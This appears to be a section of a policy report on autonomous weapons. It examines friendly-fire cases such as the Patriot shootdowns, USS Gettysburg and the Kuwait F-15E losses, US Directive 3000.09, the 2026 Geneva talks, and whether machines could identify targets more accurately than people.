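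The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has related concerns about fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender, because their status can change after launch. In 2021 it called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest.

The Patriot shootdowns support this argument only indirectly. Patriot had to tell aircraft from missiles, which differ physically in speed and flight path. Whether someone is a civilian depends on what that person is doing and why, which radar cannot measure. Failure at the easier task gives some reason to doubt that a computer could manage the harder one. But the Tornado matched a missile's profile because programmers had defined the profile too broadly, and a different weapon with better sensors and narrower criteria would not necessarily have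 the same flaw. The shootdowns also involved no civilians, no wounded and nobody trying to surrender, so they are not evidence of how well a machine would recognise such people.

The two arguments also lead to different rules. A weapon that attacks only radars at sea might satisfy the ICRC's concern about people but still sink several friendly ships if its software failed. A small drone with a single bullet could do little damage in Scharre's sense, but it could kill someone who was surrendering.

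### The Pentagon's directive

American policy is closer to Scharre's argument. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The term covers harm to people or objects the operators did not mean to target, and excessive harm to bystanders. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the directive's list of possible causes, which includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications and coding errors. The first three were clearly present in the 2003 cases, and Patriot's overly broad criteria come close to a coding error.

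The current published US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force, and to have performed well in realistic tests. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and must review them again if their algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Human-supervised defences that protect bases or vehicles from saturation attacks, such as Patriot in its automatic mode, are exempt from this senior review as long as they do not target people.

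The directive calls for appropriate human judgment, but it does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. A defence official gave a different impression in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

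On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, but also for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

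A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, to make the host country withdraw American access to its bases. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and by software that only recommends targets. Such software matters because the Tornado was shot down by a person after a computer mislabelled it.

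Another difficulty is that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, regardless of which missile or drone delivers the force. On that view, a rule that covered only the launcher would leave out the part of Patriot that went wrong in 2003.

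### The talks in Geneva

International rules have made less progress. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026. More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

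The talks ended early on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The parties settled for a weaker mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that they will continue talking until 2028. Because the new mandate also requires consensus, Russia or any other party could block the final text.

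## Would machines identify targets better than people do?

Much of the argument over autonomous weapons concerns the people a machine might kill by mistake. Human forces already kill people by mistake, and some researchers think machines could do so less often.

### Machines that can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that a robot can hold fire until it is sure of its target because it does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal. In IEEE Spectrum, Arkin calls holding fire a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and says such robots could "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant", which soldiers learn to do but sometimes find hard. He also argues that designers can leave out the emotions that cloud human judgment, and he expects robots eventually to have better sensors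 than people do.

Arkin does not want more weapons. In a published debate, he wrote that he opposed all killing, but that the current civilian toll was "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and that technology should help reduce it.

In effect, Arkin's robot could require stronger evidence before treating anyone as hostile. It would overlook more enemies, but each error would put a machine at risk instead of a soldier. This works when the robot has nobody to protect, but less well for a missile battery or a warship, where waiting too long could get the crew killed.

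Armed drones are a partial test of Arkin's idea, because their crews are out of danger, though they may still fear for the troops they are supporting. CNA (2018), a study by an American non-profit research organisation, reports that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft. The study attributes this to a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, and limits the finding to that time and place. Still, it suggests that removing the shooter from danger is not enough to protect civilians.

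### What people get wrong

CNA bases its case for automation on the mistakes people make in identifying targets. In about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, troops targeted civilians they had mistaken for fighters. In the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, fratricide accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent.

In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw a group of people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The post had come under attack every day for a week. One person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and using their scarves to carry it. The attack on the group killed one girl and wounded four.

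A good image-recognition system might have told a sickle from a rifle. It would have helped less in Uruzgan in February 2010, when a drone watched a convoy for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video recognised that children were present and told the drone's crew, but the warning never reached the troops who had to decide on the attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

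At Nasiriyah in March 2003, a unit on the ground told A-10 pilots that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. The pilots attacked the vehicles there at least eight times and killed at least ten US Marines. A machine relying on that report could have made the same mistake.

CNA researchers have since suggested ways for AI to catch such errors. They draw on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents, which CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) propose software that warns of people entering the area around a target, or of changes since planners estimated the likely civilian harm. It could also detect when a drone has lost the vehicle it was following and begun following a civilian one instead, or point out a red cross that the operators had missed.

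All of these tools advise a person, who still decides whether to fire, so CNA's evidence supports better warnings more directly than it supports weapons that choose their own targets. CNA is still open to such weapons, but would try them first in settings with few civilians, such as under water and in air defence. It argues that if they proved less dangerous to civilians than soldiers are, the law of war's duty to take feasible precautions might oblige states to use them.

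Lewis and Ilachinski doubt that armed forces will make the effort. Militaries bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively, and a precise weapon does not protect a civilian whom the shooter has mistaken for the target.

### The Vincennes and the Black Hawks

In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it climbing. A computer that used its own altitude readings would have avoided that mistake. It might still have fired, because the airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used and did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

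In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) points out that the pilots had identified the helicopters by sight before firing. They mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built type. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks, which changed their outline. An image-recognition system trained on Black Hawks with those tanks might have identified them correctly, but one trained only on Black Hawks without them might have made the same mistake as the pilots.

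### The Gettysburg

A more recent case involves the cruiser USS Gettysburg, and the Navy has published its investigation. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the carrier Harry S. Truman. Hours earlier, the carrier's group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel movement. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. As the jets came back to land on the carrier, the cruiser's crew mistook two of them for cruise missiles and fired an SM-2 missile at each. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) puts the two launches within about a minute of each other.

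TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what the aircrews saw. The first jet was an F/A-18F fitted as a tanker. Its pilot thought the missile was meant for a Houthi weapon until it turned towards them. Both crew members ejected before it hit and were rescued. The second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, was about a minute behind. Its crew had seen the explosion and considered ejecting too, but the pilot lit the afterburners instead. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

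The cruiser's IFF had been failing on and off during the deployment. Sometimes the display showed out-of-date replies or no Mode 5 replies, and sometimes the system failed to match replies with the ships' shared tracks. Link 16, the data link, had also dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shots. Nobody had properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working.

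The crew had other handicaps. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Although the Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strikes. People on board were confused about what the ship was shooting at, and the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

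Even so, investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". They accepted that the captain had low situational awareness, that the team in the ship's combat information centre could not restore it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shots. The Navy's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across it, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors who challenge a mistake firmly enough to stop it. The summary leaves out the equipment faults.

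A computer using the same IFF would also have received no reply from some jets. The size of its error would depend on whether its calculation accounted for the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten tracks near the carrier is a missile, the rest are friendly jets, and missiles never reply. A friendly jet fails to reply 2 per cent of the time when IFF is working and 80 per cent of the time when it is faulty. A computer programmed to treat the IFF as working would put the chance that a silent track was a missile at 85 per cent. If it accounted for the fault, it would put the chance at 12 per cent.

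The computer might also have used evidence the crew missed. The jets were returning to their carrier one after the other while it was recovering aircraft. Suppose such behaviour is 20 times as common among returning jets as among missiles. Then even the computer that wrongly treated the IFF as reliable would lower its estimate of the probability that a jet was a missile from 85 per cent to 22 per cent.

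This is plausible, because the investigators thought the available information weighed against firing. But some of that information was probably in voice calls or on other ships, and only a computer already connected to those sources could have used it. The radar had also only recently returned to full coverage, so the computer might have had little record of where the jets had come from.

The IFF fault was partly in software, and a Navy officer told reporters that it affected ships "across the board". The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. If those ships had been firing automatically based on IFF, they would all have had the same flaw, which is the kind of repeated failure that worries Scharre. A much simpler program, with no authority to fire, might have saved the jet by detecting that friendly replies were going stale and warning the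 watch.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Far less is publicly known about the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. CENTCOM attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. By early December it did not appear to have published any findings.

According to Rogoway (2026) in TWZ, three sources familiar with initial reports of the incident told the Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles and brought down all three jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes a similar report in Air & Space Forces Magazine. These accounts do not necessarily contradict the official one, since a country's fighters are part of its air defences.

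Video that Newdick considers probably genuine shows the F/A-18 close to one of the F-15Es. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, but thought even this "bordering on implausible". An accidental launch might explain one loss, but hardly three.

If the pilot was close enough to see the jets, image recognition could have helped. Iran does not fly F-15s, so recognising the type would have been enough to show that the jets were not Iranian. But if a controller had wrongly called them hostile, a computer that relied on the controller's identification would also have fired. To avoid this, it would have to have been set up to let identification from its own camera override the controller's.

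On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman. Two days later, in its first public explanation, the US military said a preliminary assessment attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot ejected and was in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) adds that the crash followed Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces, and that it was unclear whether anything had directly hit the jet. An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on it, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). A full investigation is under way.

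The Pentagon's chief spokesman announced the same day that the department would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new phrase does not make clear what happened to the F-16. Another crew may have mistaken it for an enemy, which better identification could prevent. Or the crew may have fired at a real drone with a missile that then homed in on the F-16. In that case the crew identified its target correctly, and the remedy would be to check that no friendly aircraft was in the missile's path, as C-RAM's computer does.

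### How accurate are machines?

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, argues that machines can already identify some air defence targets by their movement. A hypersonic missile, for example, moves very differently from an airliner. An insurgent without a uniform is much harder to distinguish from a local man who carries a gun for self-defence. Lewis would therefore approve each system only for settings where it can tell targets apart. Even air defence needs care, because Patriot's computer was also using movement when it labelled a Tornado as a missile.

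Public figures on accuracy are scarce and hard to interpret. Lewis and Ilachinski cite Chinese research that reported 92 per cent accuracy in identifying US military aircraft on runways. That figure dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. It also doesn't show how many of the objects the system picks out are really targets, which a commander would need to know. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 objects in an area are military aircraft, and that the system correctly classifies 92 per cent of the military aircraft and 92 per cent of the other objects. It would pick out 46 military aircraft and 76 other objects, so most of its choices would be wrong. Patriot had a milder version of this problem in Iraq, where real targets were also rare.

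Field trials are better evidence than collections of images. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Australian field experiments that showed software can be useful for recognising protected symbols such as the red cross. But those symbols are meant to be easy to see, and an enemy can paint one on an ammunition truck.

Decoys are a harder test because an enemy designs them to fool the sensor. An inflatable tank with a heater inside may look like a real tank on both ordinary and thermal cameras. Lewis warns that the data available to a weapon may all be consistent and still be wrong, with no operator there to step in. He suggests comparing data from several systems, since a decoy that fools a camera may not fool a radar. Decoys fool people too, but a decoy that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every other copy.

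Unfamiliar conditions cause similar problems. A system trained on clear pictures of desert vehicles may do badly in snow or smoke, or when crews have covered the vehicles with branches. Retraining can help, but Lewis points out that a system that keeps learning in the field may no longer behave as it did when it passed its tests.

The human error rate is not well known either. CNA's figure for Afghanistan is a share of casualties, so it does not show how often soldiers were wrong when they judged someone to be hostile. Calculating that would require counting the correct judgments as well. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with a program's score on a set of pictures.

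### How good is good enough?

If a machine did beat people in a fair comparison, Lewis describes two standards for judging the result. The philosopher Robert Sparrow would require the machine to be perfect at telling civilians from fighters, because human soldiers can be expected not to target civilians. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept a machine that put civilians at less risk than a human soldier does. Lewis prefers the second standard because soldiers do not meet the first. But he expects that machines will have to do better than people before anyone trusts them, since people forgive one another's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

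A lower error rate would not satisfy Sparrow. In *Robots and Respect*, he concedes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

A machine could also be useful without being better than people if it made different mistakes. Suppose a crew wrongly labels 2 per cent of friendly aircraft as hostile, a computer wrongly labels 5 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. If the ship fires only when both label an aircraft hostile, the share of friendly aircraft at risk falls to 0.1 per cent. But the ship would also miss more attackers. If the crew recognises 95 per cent of attackers and the computer 92 per cent, both will recognise only about 87 per cent.

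That may be too many misses for a ship under missile attack, and there may be no time for a second opinion. CNA gives the example of supersonic sea-skimming missiles, which leave very little time to react, and Hawley accepts automation against mass raids for a similar reason. Human and machine errors are also hard to keep unrelated. On the Gettysburg, the crew and the computer would have relied on the same faulty IFF, so the computer might well have agreed with the crew.
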